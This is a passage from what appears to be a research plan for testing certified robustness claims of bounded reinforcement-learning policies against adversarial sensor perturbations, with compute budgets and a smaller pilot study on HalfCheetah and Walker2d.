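Nie and colleagues measure the certified action rate only on the path an agent takes without an attack, so a better test of claim 5 is to count the episodes in which every decision is certified. SortRL's rate on BankHeist is 99.7%, but if the uncertified decisions were spread at random, only about half of all 200-decision stretches would be fully certified. The test should use budgets of 5/255 and above, for which the paper gives no certificates.

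For robots, the question is how much of the motor's range an attacker can control. On HalfCheetah, the attacker's largest perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.62 and commands run from −1 to 1, so once L exceeds about 3.2, the guarantee no longer rules out the attacker moving a command across its whole range. If no policy with L below that value can run properly, claim 5 fails for this robot and attack budget.

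A certificate can also be wrong because of an error in the code that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe a flaw in published certification code that let a model appear certified on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the certificates allowed. Attacking certified decisions within their certified radius can expose such errors, because a single changed action proves that the certificate is wrong. This would be a good test for SortRL, whose last two layers are ordinary linear ones.

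The hardware tests so far, including the one by Shin and colleagues, mostly concern shaking. Claim 6 could be tested with a small program on the robot that alters the sensor readings before they reach the policy. The program would use an attacker trained in simulation against the policy being tested and limited to gradual changes. The robot would walk in a safety harness under each of three policies (ordinary, adversarially trained and bounded), all chosen for equal natural return in simulation. Distinguishing a 20% fall rate from a 50% one takes roughly 40 trials per policy, which is feasible in a few days of lab time.

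### What it would cost

Andam and colleagues' attacks took 1,382 CPU-hours per agent. At that rate, one agent in each of the 60 cells would take 82,920 CPU-hours, or 27 days on a 128-core machine. But one agent per cell would not give a curve or show how much training runs vary. Five settings per cell (the unprotected baseline needs only one) make 288 agents and about 400,000 CPU-hours. With five seeds each, the total is about 2 million CPU-hours, or 83 days on 1,000 cores, before tuning and the extra attacks for claims 3 and 4. Training is a small part of the total, at one to five hours per agent for the existing methods.

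Much of the software needed for these experiments already exists. The advrl library from Andam and colleagues contains PPO, SA-Reg, RADIAL, PA-ATLA and all three learned attacks, each in a separate file, and a configuration file selects the policy network. Barbara and colleagues published code for the pendulum and Pong, and the Pong code includes all the bounded layers in the design except SortNet. The appendix by Nie and colleagues gives the formulas and settings needed to rebuild it.

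The appendix of advrl gives a formula for the gradient search inside PA-ATLA that omits the director's target action, although the main text includes it. Without the target, the search would only maximize the change in the action, and the director would have no effect. The omission is probably a misprint, because different PA-AD settings produced very different returns, but the formula needs checking before anyone relies on it.

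### A smaller first study

A first study could leave out Hopper, where no agent in the large evaluation scored more than about 1,570 points under attack. It could also leave out spectral normalisation, which is too loose; SortNet, which needs a teacher; and Cayley, which did worse than Sandwich on Pong at small L. RADIAL and PA-ATLA could wait for a later study.

That leaves unconstrained and Sandwich networks, with ordinary training and SA-Reg, on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. For each robot, there would be one unconstrained agent with ordinary training, three unconstrained agents trained with SA-Reg at different values of κ, and six Sandwich agents, with three values of L for each kind of training. With three seeds each, this comes to 60 agents.

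Leaving out PA-AD would save the most computing time, two thirds of the total. In the one case where Andam and colleagues found it the most damaging attack, it beat Robust Sarsa by only 8 points. Robust Sarsa and SA-RL alone take 447 CPU-hours per agent, so the study would need 26,820 CPU-hours, or about nine days on 128 cores. The best few Sandwich policies should still be tested against PA-AD, since nobody has compared these attacks on bounded policies.

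For claim 1, a loss for the Sandwich policies would be more informative than a win. If SA-Reg alone beats every Sandwich policy at equal natural return, the claim fails for this kind of robot, and the larger experiment can concentrate on combinations. If the Sandwich policies win, they will have beaten a fairly weak baseline on Walker2d, where SA-Reg does well only when combined with RADIAL. The next step would then be to train unconstrained agents with both penalties.
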